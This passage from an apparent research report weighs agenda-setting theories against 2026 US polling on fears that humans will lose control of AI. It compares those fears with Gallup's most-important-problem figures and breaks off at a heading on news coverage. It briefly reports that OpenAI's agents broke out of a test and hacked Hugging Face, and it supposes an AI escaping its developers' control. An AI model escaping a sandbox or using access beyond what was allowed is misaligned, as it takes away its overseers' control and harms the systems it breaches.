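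Kingdon found that crises mattered more in transport than in health. Mowl, who summarises Kingdon's book in a paper for an MIT course, says that people mentioned crises more often where the problem was otherwise hard to see and the harm was concentrated in one place. For example, a rusting bridge attracts little notice until it falls. Kingdon also found that officials' personal experiences and powerful symbols mostly reinforced existing ideas and seldom put a subject on the agenda by themselves.

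Kingdon's account implies that alarm about AI achieves little without a usable proposal. A bad accident would help those who want to restrict AI only if they already had a measure that officials considered workable and a government willing to adopt it. His account also implies that a law on advanced AI could pass while hardly any voters were thinking about the subject, a possibility that theories of public opinion leave out.

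Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* defines as sudden, rare and harmful. Such an event reveals harm that has already happened or could happen later, and it gives groups that want change a reason to mobilise. His book *After Disaster* (1997) compared several kinds of disaster, including oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they led to different kinds of politics. The Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in 1989 did highly visible damage, and public outrage ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over an oil spill cleanup law. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Its effects were intangible, and the two sides of the nuclear power debate were already far apart.

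This comparison suggests that an AI accident would change policy only if people could see the damage and the politics of AI were unsettled enough for the event to change minds. An AI system that escapes its developers' control inside a computer network may cause no visible damage, which would make it more like Three Mile Island than the oil spill. The AI incidents of 2026 are a test of this. A gradual handover of decisions to machines might never produce an event at all. De Garis came close to this view in 2001, when he argued that mass rejection of AI would require a harmful incident.

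### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), asked why most policies hardly change for decades and then change a great deal within a few years. They begin by arguing that Congress and the president cannot attend to everything and so leave most subjects to small, specialised communities of officials, legislators and interest groups. Each community depends on a policy image, a widely accepted understanding of its subject, and tends to ignore information that does not fit. For years, for example, the people in charge of pesticides treated them as a means to bigger harvests and paid little attention to the environmental damage.

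Such an arrangement can survive a lot of bad news. But once a rival image of the subject becomes credible, new groups get involved and look for a committee, court or agency that will listen to them. Each success attracts more attention, which brings in more groups. The community that used to control the subject loses its monopoly, and new rules and agencies take its place. Attention then moves elsewhere, and a new period of stability begins.

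The theory also predicts that, because governments ignore problems and then overreact, there should be many tiny policy changes, few moderate ones, and more enormous ones than a bell curve would produce. If governments adjusted policy in proportion to the problems they faced, most changes would be moderate. In later work Baumgartner and Jones found the predicted pattern in American federal budgets.

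On this account, years of political indifference to AI are weak evidence about what will follow. While AI's public image was that of a source of growth, a small community of companies and technical agencies could manage the subject, and warnings about loss of control could accumulate without visible effect until that image changed. The theory is a limited guide to the future because it does not predict when the change would happen, or whether it would happen at all, and a lack of attention now is consistent with either outcome.

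### How an issue comes to divide parties

A burst of attention could change laws and agencies without dividing the parties. Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, used the case of racial desegregation to study how an issue comes to divide the parties. In what they call issue evolution, an issue rises from obscurity and becomes so contentious, for so long, that it changes what the parties stand for. The issue must cut across the existing division between the parties, not just add to it.

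In their model, the process starts when members of Congress begin to take positions that differ by party. Voters slowly notice that the parties disagree on the issue. Then their feelings about the parties change, and over many years some of them switch parties. Adams argued in *Abortion* (1997) that abortion had transformed the two main American parties through the same kind of process.

The issue also has to be simple enough to follow. According to Ricottone's reading notes on this research, *Issues Evolution Model*, an issue must stay on party platforms for years, and people must be able to be for or against it without much nuance. The question of whether to build machines that could displace humans meets the second requirement, but most actual AI proposals do not. Few voters could say, for example, whether they favour a particular reporting threshold for the computing power used in training.

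Members of Congress can be observed to move before voters do, which is the reverse of de Garis's order, in which the public moves first and politicians follow. This doesn't prove that politicians lead, because they may be anticipating a change they sense in their voters. If Carmines and Stimson are right, widespread alarm about AI will not divide the parties while their leaders sound the same, because voters will have no difference to respond to. A split among leaders could matter even when few people name AI as the country's most important problem.

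### Rival predictions

Downs disagrees with Baumgartner and Jones less than he may seem to. Critics have faulted him for ignoring how a surge of attention reshapes institutions, but he wrote that the programmes created during a surge usually survive it. They differ over how much these programmes matter. Downs thought they keep up a modest level of effort on a problem that remains largely unsolved, while Baumgartner and Jones think they can change who makes the decisions, which can shape policy for decades after the public has lost interest.

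Suppose the share of Americans who name AI on Gallup's question rises from 2% to 12% after an accident, then falls back to 3% within two years, and Congress creates a licensing agency in the meantime. Downs would be right about the public. If the agency went on to decide which systems companies could build, Baumgartner and Jones would be right about policy. If both parties had voted for the agency, Carmines and Stimson would not call the change an issue evolution. Species dominance would then have failed at least two of the three tests, despite having a large effect on government.

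The theories can also be hard to refute. Downs gave his stages no fixed length, so a quiet year could belong to the first, fourth or fifth stage. The table therefore lists observations that would favour one theory over the others, most of which would require several years of data.

| Theory | Prediction for loss of control to AI | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (McCombs and Shaw) | People think about it when the news covers it | Mentions in surveys rise and fall shortly after coverage of loss of control does |
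| Obtrusiveness (Zucker) | News has a strong influence at first, then a weaker one | Coverage changes people's priorities on loss of control more than on jobs or prices |
| Public arenas (Hilgartner and Bosk) | Rival problems and newer definitions of AI displace it | Stories about loss of control drop when another drama begins, with no change in the risk |
| Finite pool of worry (Weber) | Other crises reduce fear of AI | Separate ratings of worry about AI fall during a recession or war |
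| Issue-attention cycle (Downs) | Alarm, then fading as costs become clear | Interest declines after a debate about what restrictions would cost, although the problem remains |
| Three streams (Kingdon) | Action depends on a ready proposal and a willing government | A law passes soon after a change of government, using a proposal that is years old |
| Focusing events (Birkland) | Little action without visible harm | An accident with visible damage leads to a law, and one without it does not |
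| Stability and bursts (Baumgartner and Jones) | Long neglect, then rapid and lasting change | New institutions take control of AI policy and keep it after public interest falls |
| Issue evolution (Carmines and Stimson) | No party conflict until leaders take sides | Votes in Congress split by party first, and voters divide years later |

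## Surveys of fear that humans will lose control

In an Ipsos poll of 3,526 registered US voters in the six days to 5 October 2026, 62% said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. That answer combines two prospects, so voters who expect humans to lose control of AI but survive can't easily say so.

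An earlier Ipsos survey for Reuters came closer to separating the two. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% of the 4,446 adults interviewed in August 2025 said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. According to Government Technology, an American magazine, 58% feared that AI "could risk the future of humankind". Some of the 67% may not have been thinking of disobedient machines, since "consequences" could include unemployment or fake videos.

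Support for human control of AI is wider still. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, surveyed American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But about as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also considered economic growth and limiting environmental harm highly important. Respondents did not have to choose between these goals.

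The Los Angeles Times article quotes a Minnesota truck driver, Ron Theusch, who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also mentioned the film *The Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humans, and said he could do nothing to control AI. A poll about extinction might well count him as worried, although he worries more about losing his job.

Another poll, by the research firm Public First for Politico, asked 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026 how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These groups total 63%, almost the same as the Reuters figure, but fewer than a third of the people in them chose the strongest answer.

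### "Could" and "likely"

People who put the chance of disaster at 1% and people who put it at 90% can both truthfully agree that AI could destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said in September that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Someone who shares that alarming estimate could still answer "no" if a pollster asked whether extinction was likely.

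The share of Americans who express fear falls by about half when pollsters ask whether the danger is more than possible. In a survey by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters in a poll for the magazine The Argument said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Nearly all of them did not name AI as one of their two most important issues.

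| Reported by | Dates and sample, 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Blaze (Politico poll) | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Reuters | Six days to 5 October, 3,526 registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% |
| The Blaze (Politico poll) | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | At least a significant risk | 37% |
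| The Pulse of NH (ABC/Post/Ipsos poll) | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Extinction from AI is likely | 27% |
| The Blaze (Politico poll) | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

About three in five Americans think the disaster is possible, and between a quarter and a third call it likely or rate the risk as high. Even the smaller share may overstate how many people expect it to happen. A respondent might call a 5% chance of extinction a high risk because so much is at stake, and some of the 17% who chose "almost certainly" may have been expressing dislike of AI rather than making a forecast.

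Extinction came last among the five dangers in the ABC News survey. Respondents more often saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), causing people to lose the ability to make their own decisions without it (62%) and increasing inequality (54%). Losing the ability to make decisions resembles a gradual loss of control in which no machine disobeys anyone, but it could also mean only that people forget how to plan a trip or write a letter.

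### Fear before and after the events of 2026

Americans had new reasons to worry about AI in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. In September a researcher left Anthropic with a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and the company's chief executive called for a slowdown. The Straits Times reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown.

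Fear of losing control seems not to have risen in response. Reuters describes its October figure of 62% as roughly the same share of voters as in August 2025. The 58% reported in August 2025 is not directly comparable, because it is for all adults and the 62% is for registered voters. The share of voters who said the government should not use AI to choose the target of a military strike did rise over the same period, from 49% to 57%.

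The fear was already common in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation. The poll surveyed 4,415 adults in May 2023, and 22% disagreed while 17% were undecided, according to Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023). Because a threat to civilisation is not quite the same as a threat to humankind, small differences between these figures and later ones mean little.

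Concern has varied more in a series of polls by the company YouGov, which asks people how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the spring of 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned, though YouGov noted that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. By late 2024 the share had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs, a trade publication. YouGov (2025) then recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

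The ten-point fall after 2023 is too large to be sampling error. The later six-point rise is less certain, because the June survey has a margin of error of about four points. If the March survey had the same margin, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly six points. In early 2026 YouGov asked instead about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. This figure should logically be at least as high as the one for AI, since AI is a technology, but people may worry more when asked about a specific danger.

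General unease about AI also rose before 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share answering "more concerned" was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest survey was in late June 2026, before OpenAI's disclosure.

These polls could still have missed a change in the strength of the fear. Suppose the events of 2026 raised a voter's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity from 2% in 2025 to 30%. She would agree both times that AI "could" do it, so the Reuters figure would not change. Only a question about probability, repeated in the same words, would measure the increase.

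### Agreement and sponsorship

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Making respondents choose between statements can reduce it. Noble Predictive Insights did this in an April 2025 survey of 2,527 registered voters, described in Rowland's *Most Americans Want Government To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. 33% chose the statement that AI threatens humanity and the federal government must regulate it, while 31% chose the statement that AI will eliminate many jobs and needs federal regulation but isn't a threat to humanity.

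The 33% is little more than half of what Reuters found, but acquiescence can't explain the whole gap, because "poses a threat" is a stronger claim than "could". The options also combined beliefs about AI with views on regulation, so someone who feared for humanity but distrusted the federal government had no suitable option.

Americans do not accept every gloomy statement about AI either. In a July 2026 report, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% disagreed with the claim that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, probably inflates the figures for fear somewhat, but this result shows that people are not simply agreeing with everything.

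Advocacy groups pay for some polls and can choose wording that suits them. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI, commissioned YouGov to question 1,001 voters in July 2023. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 86% thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, and three in four Democrats and Republicans alike believed it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Reuters had found 61% two months earlier with a different question. The word "eventually" probably explains some of the difference, because respondents can say yes even if they think the threat is centuries away.

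But news organisations with no stated position on AI also find majorities, so sponsorship does not explain the main result. Leading questions do not always produce higher figures, either. The American campaign group Demand Progress asked in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, and gave biological weapons, nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. Only 63% said yes.

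That question is mostly about people misusing AI, which is a separate fear from losing control of it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked about the two fears separately in mid-September. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

### How fast AI is developing

Polls on the speed of AI development get a lot of news coverage, but they measure fear of losing control only indirectly. In the AP-NORC survey, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Someone might answer "too fast" because they fear human extinction, or because a relative can't find work as a programmer. CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

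The figures also vary too much between pollsters to show a trend. A Fox News poll in January 2026 found that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April, Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) reported 44%. A month later, a YouGov poll for The Economist found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Opinion is unlikely to have moved by 27 points in a month, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in samples, wording or answer options. For the same reason, the difference between the April figure and AP-NORC's 64% in September may not reflect a real rise in concern.

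Support weakens as the proposed restriction gets stricter. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI down would be good and 13% said it would be bad, with the rest unsure or not answering. In Politico's poll the same month, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, since most thought that the United States had to compete with China and that AI could lead to medical discoveries.

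### Party and age

Democrats are now more fearful than Republicans. In the ABC News survey, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The gap is wider on the speed of AI development. In an AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too fast (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

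The divide is narrower in Politico's poll, which sorted people by their 2024 vote. On the left, 72% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 61% on the right, and 17% of each side thought destruction almost certain. CBS reported that views did not closely follow party. A Republican leader who dismissed the danger would therefore disagree with many of the party's voters.

In 2023 the difference was reversed, with 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 expressing concern about AI's possible harm to humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters, Tech Newsday reported. Among evangelical Christians, 32% strongly agreed that AI endangers humankind, compared with 24% of others.

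The change of president may explain the reversal. Biden was in office in 2023, and Trump, president since 2025, has argued against slowing AI down. Each president's supporters may have been less willing to see a danger that their own government was not stopping. This would fit the theory of issue evolution, in which voters respond to differences between party leaders, but two polls with different questions are weak evidence for it.

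Polls conflict on whether younger or older people are more wary of AI. AP-NORC found that 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. Pew Research Center also reports that general concern is still rising among adults under 30, whereas among older adults it rose mainly in the first two years after 2021. But in a 2025 poll by Axios and Harris, 91% of baby boomers and only 74% of Generation Z wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. Millennials were the least cautious, at 63%. Young people may have grown more worried since then, or the two questions may appeal to different people, since "getting it right" sounds like advice about product quality.

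### Other countries

International surveys about AI mostly measure general mood, and they suggest that American anxiety is not typical worldwide. An Ipsos survey of 32 countries found people about evenly divided between excitement and nervousness, according to the Social Science Research Council. Respondents in Asia and Latin America were more likely to think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, while those in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous.

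People in several European countries have also become more positive about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the share who thought its benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain, and by 9 in China. In the United States, Pew's measure of concern rose by 12 points over the same years. The two questions differ, but results from one country can't be generalized to others.

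These surveys don't show how much people abroad fear losing control of AI, because people can have that fear and still expect AI to do more good than harm. They do show that countries differ in how much people trust their governments to deal with AI. Axios cites a 2023 study of 17 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 71% thought regulation of AI was necessary. The share who were confident that their government could regulate it was 86% in China and 70% in India, but 49% in the United States and 45% in the United Kingdom. Some Chinese respondents may have been unwilling to criticise their government. If the difference is real, though, the same level of fear would probably cause less political conflict in China than in the United Kingdom.

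### The question de Garis asked

None of these results comes from asking people whether machines should replace humans as the dominant species. According to the research site Our World in Data, YouGov regularly asks Americans whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, but that is a forecast about technology. Someone could expect machines to become far more intelligent than humans and still obey them.

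The Wisconsin survey comes closer to measuring fear of losing control. In it, 46.2% of respondents disagreed with the statement that humanity should not have the power to create AI. However, the statement does not mention AI that could displace humans, so people who disagreed may have been thinking of software that reads medical scans.

De Garis's audiences divided about evenly on whether to build artilects that might wipe humanity out. In Politico's survey, 48% supported a pause, 31% opposed one and 22% did not know, a narrower split than the nine-to-one majority he had originally expected. But people can support a temporary pause without opposing the eventual construction of such machines. Testing his claim would require asking a representative sample his own question and how strongly they felt about it.

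Polls on the speed of AI development show little sign of the two hostile camps Hugo de Garis predicted. The most common position is that AI should continue, but more slowly and with government restrictions, which would satisfy neither a committed Cosmist nor a committed Terran.

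## Surveys of how important people think AI is

About three in five American voters say AI could get out of control and put humankind at risk, but hardly any Americans name it when asked an open-ended question about the country's most important problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table counts AI under "Advancement of computers/technology", which 1% of Americans named in each month from August to October 2026 and fewer than 0.5% named in each month from May to July. In October, 26% named the government or poor leadership, 17% the cost of living, 15% the economy in general and 9% immigration.

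The rise to 1% in August may be a response to events, but it could also be chance. Gallup (2026) finished its July interviews on the 19th, before OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and the figure rose in the next survey. But Gallup rounds to whole numbers, so the true change could have been from 0.4% to 0.6%. In a survey of about a thousand people, that is about two people, and a difference of two or three could easily be chance. The figure had also been 1% in December 2025 and April 2026.

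By November, AI faced more competition from other public concerns. Scripps News' *Democrats get post-election boost as Americans remain negative on economy* reported that 20% named the cost of living or inflation, matching the highest reading in more than 40 years.

AI is therefore far below the 10% in the first of the three tests. Even the 1% is not all about human control, because Gallup's category covers every complaint about technology, including smartphones.

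### Other surveys of priorities

Gallup's question may be unusually likely to miss concern about AI, because most people name only one or two problems. The AP-NORC Center's *2026* (2025) describes a December 2025 survey in which 1,146 adults listed up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in the coming year. The question also mentioned problems facing "the United States and the world", so it allowed for global dangers, which Gallup's wording excludes.

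AI still did not make the top ten. Immigration came first with 44% and taxes came tenth with 13%, so AI's share must have been below 13%. How far below is unclear, because the published brief reports only some of the smaller issues. The survey also came before the AI incidents of 2026. In Napolitan News Service's (2026) open-ended survey of May 2026, AI was not among the three most common answers from either party's voters.

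The best evidence that AI is becoming more important to people comes from Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm that tests how political messages affect support for Democrats. Its slide presentation *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, with surveys up to March 2026, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues but reported that it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

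Both findings can be true, because an issue that starts near the bottom can rise a long way and still be unimportant to most voters. Gallup's rounded figures would hide an increase from 0.1% to 0.4% in the share of Americans who name AI, while a survey that asks about AI directly can detect it moving from, say, 36th place to 29th. Gallup's question would therefore probably pick up a change in AI's importance only after AI had moved a lot in the lower ranks.

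Even when people choose from a list of issues, most of those who fear AI do not make it a priority. Nearly all the voters in The Argument's poll who expected extinction left AI out of their two most important issues.

### How much of the gap comes from the questions

The gap of about 60 points between fear of AI and the priority people give it is similar to the gaps for other issues. Pew Research Center's *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which 5,103 adults rated a list of problems. Gallup asked its open-ended question in the same month.

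| Problem | Called it "a very big problem" (Pew Research Center) | Named it unprompted (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| Health care (Pew asked about affordability) | 73% | 3% |
| Inflation (Gallup includes the cost of living) | 66% | 11% |
| Federal budget deficit (Gallup includes the debt) | 64% | 2% |
| Unemployment (Gallup includes jobs) | 36% | 2% |

The deficit is the closest match to AI. Nearly two-thirds of Americans call it a very big problem, but only one in fifty names it unprompted. Most problems that worry people get very few mentions when each person gives only one or two answers, so the low figure for AI doesn't show that people were insincere when they told pollsters they feared it.

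Gallup's October surveys show how much listing the issues can change the results. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran led voters' priorities when Gallup named the issues. Climate change came last of the 11 topics, but 29% of registered voters still called it extremely important to their vote, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. Only 1% of Americans named the environment or climate change in that month's open-ended question. Similarly, 30% of voters could call AI extremely important when a survey lists it, even if only 1% name it in Gallup's open-ended question.

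### What would have to shrink

People can give Gallup more than one answer, so the percentages in its table add up to more than 100%. In October they added up to 137%, including 4% who had no opinion. The other 96% named an average of about 1.4 problems each.

For AI to rise from 1% to 10%, those 100 people would have to mention it nine more times. If the total stayed at 133, other answers would fall from 132 to 123, or by about 7%. If they all shrank in proportion, the government would go from 26% to about 24%, the cost of living from 17% to 16%, the economy from 15% to 14%, and immigration from 9% to just over 8%. If all nine mentions came from a single issue instead, immigration would disappear from the table, or the cost of living would lose about half its mentions.

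If people name more problems, AI can gain mentions without any other problem losing them. If nine in every 100 people added AI to the answers they already give, the average number of problems named per person would rise from about 1.4 to 1.5.

The limit on mentions therefore does little to stop AI from reaching 10%. Answers often move by 10 points, as when the share naming any economic problem rose from 28% in July 2026 to 38% in August. But the limit does prevent many issues from being at 10% at the same time, so AI would have to stay ahead of most other issues to remain there.

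### Answers counted under other headings

Gallup's staff sort thousands of replies into a few dozen categories, and they probably put some replies about AI outside the technology category. Complaints that AI is taking jobs could go under unemployment, and a reply like "AI is going to wipe us out" might go under "other non-economic" problems if the person sorting it did not see it as a complaint about technology.

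We can put a rough upper limit on the number of hidden answers. In October, unemployment and jobs were at 1% and other non-economic problems were at 3%. If all those answers had really been about AI, which is very unlikely, the total including the technology row would have been 5%. The same sum for September is higher, because the "other" category was larger, but at 7% it is still below 10%.

Answers about electricity bills are harder to identify, since they could be included in the 17% for the cost of living. Someone who answers "my electric bill" is naming a price, even if a data centre raised it, and we could count that answer as concern about AI only if we knew what the person blamed for the increase.

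Researchers can also regroup the answers by other rules. In *Most Important Problem*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2023) assigned Gallup's answers to the policy topics they also use for other records of government attention. This makes it easier to compare public attention with that of Congress, but it depends on the answers Gallup published. Researchers would need respondents' original words to separate worries about human control from other worries about AI.

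### Distance in time

Few people who fear AI treat it as a priority. One possible reason is that Gallup asks about problems facing the country "today", and most people may think of a machine takeover as a problem for later. In experiments by Yeager and colleagues, asking about the world's future greatly increased mentions of the environment but barely changed those of nuclear weapons. If the same question increased mentions of AI as much as it did those of the environment, AI would be one of the leading answers, but if it had as little effect as it did for nuclear weapons, AI would remain near the bottom. Finding out would require repeating the experiment now.

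Blue Rose's surveys show a similar pattern for jobs. In March 2026, 79% of respondents were concerned that young people would find fewer opportunities because of AI, and 77% that it would eliminate industries faster than new ones could appear. Fewer (56%) were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year. The questions also differ in who would be affected, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to the difference in timeframe.

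The 56% is also odd because, in the same set of questions, only 52% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year for any reason. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the AI figure should have been the smaller one. Mentioning AI seems to have made people slightly more worried. Some of the fear in polls may likewise appear when an interviewer raises the subject and disappear soon after the interview, which would help explain why so little of it shows up in answers to open-ended questions.

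### Personal experience

People notice prices every time they buy petrol or food, but no voter has lived through a loss of control to AI. Rowland, who covers polling for the American news service The Center Square, put this explanation to the opinion researcher Karlyn Bowman, who said that people feel price rises immediately, whereas issues such as government debt are more abstract and do not enter their daily lives. In the October 2026 poll that Rowland (2026) described, registered voters picked three issues from a list of 21. Of these voters, 46% picked inflation and 13% picked the national debt and government spending, although the government was spending more on interest than on defence.

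The poll also suggests that people respond more to particular prices than to official statistics. The share choosing inflation rose by five points between August and October, while the latest published inflation rate was 3.4% both times. Petrol prices, however, rose by 9% in September. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) similarly concluded from a survey of 107 countries that people's daily experiences and perceptions shape national concerns more than external indicators alone.

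But people also name problems they have not experienced. The government is at the top of Gallup's table, yet most of the 26% who named it have probably never dealt with a president or a member of Congress. Many who name immigration learn about it mainly from the news. An issue that people have not experienced can still become important, but Zucker's work on unobtrusive issues suggests that its importance depends more on news coverage and politicians' arguments.

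Experience with AI's more ordinary effects has not led many people to name them as the country's biggest problem either. More than seven in ten people told Blue Rose that they were worried about AI's effect on jobs and wages, but the share who named unemployment or jobs as the biggest problem in Gallup's surveys stayed between 1% and 3% from March to October 2026. As with extinction, then, many people worry about AI's effect on jobs without making it a priority. Worry about jobs may become a priority more easily once many people have lost theirs.

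### Competition from other problems

If people rarely mention AI because they are more worried about prices and wars, mentions of AI should rise when those problems ease. Between June and July 2026, the share of Americans naming any economic problem fell from 36% to 28%, but the share naming technology stayed below 0.5%. Mentions of immigration rose from 9% to 12% and mentions of race relations from 3% to 5%, while people named slightly fewer problems overall. In August, mentions of technology rose to 1% even though economic mentions went back up by ten points.

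Two months is a short period to judge from, and a half-point change in the share of people naming AI could be noise. Gallup's longer record shows that room for other subjects regularly opens up as concern about the dominant ones falls. In February 2009, 86% of Americans named an economic problem, compared with 9% in July 2020. Other subjects have plenty of room in a year like 2020, but something still has to make people think of AI rather than an epidemic or the president.

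AP-NORC's survey is stronger evidence that competition from other issues is not the main reason most people don't name AI. Respondents could give up to five answers, so someone who named inflation, immigration and health care still had room for AI, but most people evidently didn't name it. AI seems to rank so low for most Americans that they would not name it even if one or two of the leading problems went away.

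Competition between issues could still matter more for an issue that is already near the top. *Trump hits a new low* (Strength In Numbers, 2026) reports that in November 42% of Americans chose prices from a list as the single most important problem, the highest share in 18 surveys since May 2025. Politicians who want to talk to these voters about AI have a reason to focus on how it affects the cost of living, which would move attention further from human dominance.

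### The sense that a vote would change nothing

A voter might also leave AI out because she thinks no government can do anything about it. For example, the truck driver Ron Theusch told the Los Angeles Times that he could do nothing to control AI. Blue Rose found that 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, and that 67% distrusted assurances from political and technology leaders that AI would not destroy jobs on a large scale.

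Americans are just as pessimistic about the government's ability to handle other problems, though. In AP-NORC's survey, only 11% of respondents were extremely or very confident that the federal government could make progress on the country's important problems in 2026, and 66% were slightly or not at all confident. Among Democrats, only 2% were extremely or very confident. Respondents still listed immigration, health care and inflation as priorities, so general distrust of the government can't explain why they listed these problems and not AI.

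A narrower version of the idea avoids this objection. People may believe that a different government would change immigration policy but that neither party would do anything different about AI. Voters who believe this have little reason to consider AI when choosing a candidate, however much they fear it. To test this, researchers would have to ask people who fear AI whether they think the parties differ on it, then check whether those who see a difference are more likely to name AI as a priority.

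Of the four explanations, distance in time has the best experimental support, but none of it comes from questions about AI. Lack of personal experience probably also contributes. Competition from other problems seems to explain less, because few people named AI even when they could have named more problems. Distrust of government also seems to explain less, because people name other problems that they don't trust the government to solve.

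### More dislike, but not more priority

Growing hostility to AI has so far not made it a priority for the public. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said in 2026 that AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of people naming technology in response to Gallup's open-ended question hardly changed, although that figure covers all adults and could hide a small rise among the young.

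In Dennison and Kriesi's data, immigration in Europe followed the opposite pattern. Opinions stayed steady while salience changed, and the radical right vote followed salience. If AI politics works the same way, polls showing that people like AI less each year are little help in predicting whether it will affect elections.

### What people mean when they call AI important

People who answer "AI" to Gallup's question could mean different things. A programmer might have lost her job, a homeowner might blame a data centre for his bills, a mother might dislike how much time her son spends talking to a chatbot, and a retired engineer might think humans will lose control. Gallup would count all four answers in its technology category. If one in four people in that category shared the engineer's worry, loss of human control would be the top problem for about 0.25% of Americans.

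The true proportion could be higher, because the programmer could have answered "jobs" and the homeowner "the cost of living". Those worries have everyday names, but someone who fears the machines themselves has to mention AI or technology. The few people who mention either may therefore be more concerned about human control than the larger number who would choose AI from a list. This is a guess, and reading the original answers would settle it.

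Blue Rose argues that voters' concerns about AI are mostly economic. It says that people experience AI and the cost of living as one threat, in which a system already rigged for the elite gets a new tool to use against them, and that they want to know who is looking out for them. Some of its results fit this argument. When given a choice, 58% wanted the government to prioritize help for workers who lose their jobs to AI over incentives for technology companies, while 20% preferred the incentives.

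However, most of the questions about AI in the presentation concern jobs, wages or profits, so respondents had few chances to express any other worry. When Blue Rose asked what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans, 17% said it would be mostly beneficial to people and 69% said mostly harmful, which is almost as high as the figures for jobs. Its surveys show that economic worry about AI is widespread, but not that people care more about the economic effects than about human control.

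The ABC News survey covered both jobs and extinction, and about twice as many people saw a high risk to jobs. But ratings of risk don't measure importance, since a person might care more about an unlikely extinction than about likely layoffs. To learn which concern matters more, pollsters could add a follow-up question for people who name AI as the most important problem or pick it from a list, asking what worries them most about AI and recording their answers verbatim.

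## News coverage and the events that drive it

If Zucker is right about unobtrusive issues, whether people think about losing control of AI depends largely on the news. So it matters how often journalists write about that danger, rather than about AI in general, and what prompts them to do so.

### Which risks journalists report

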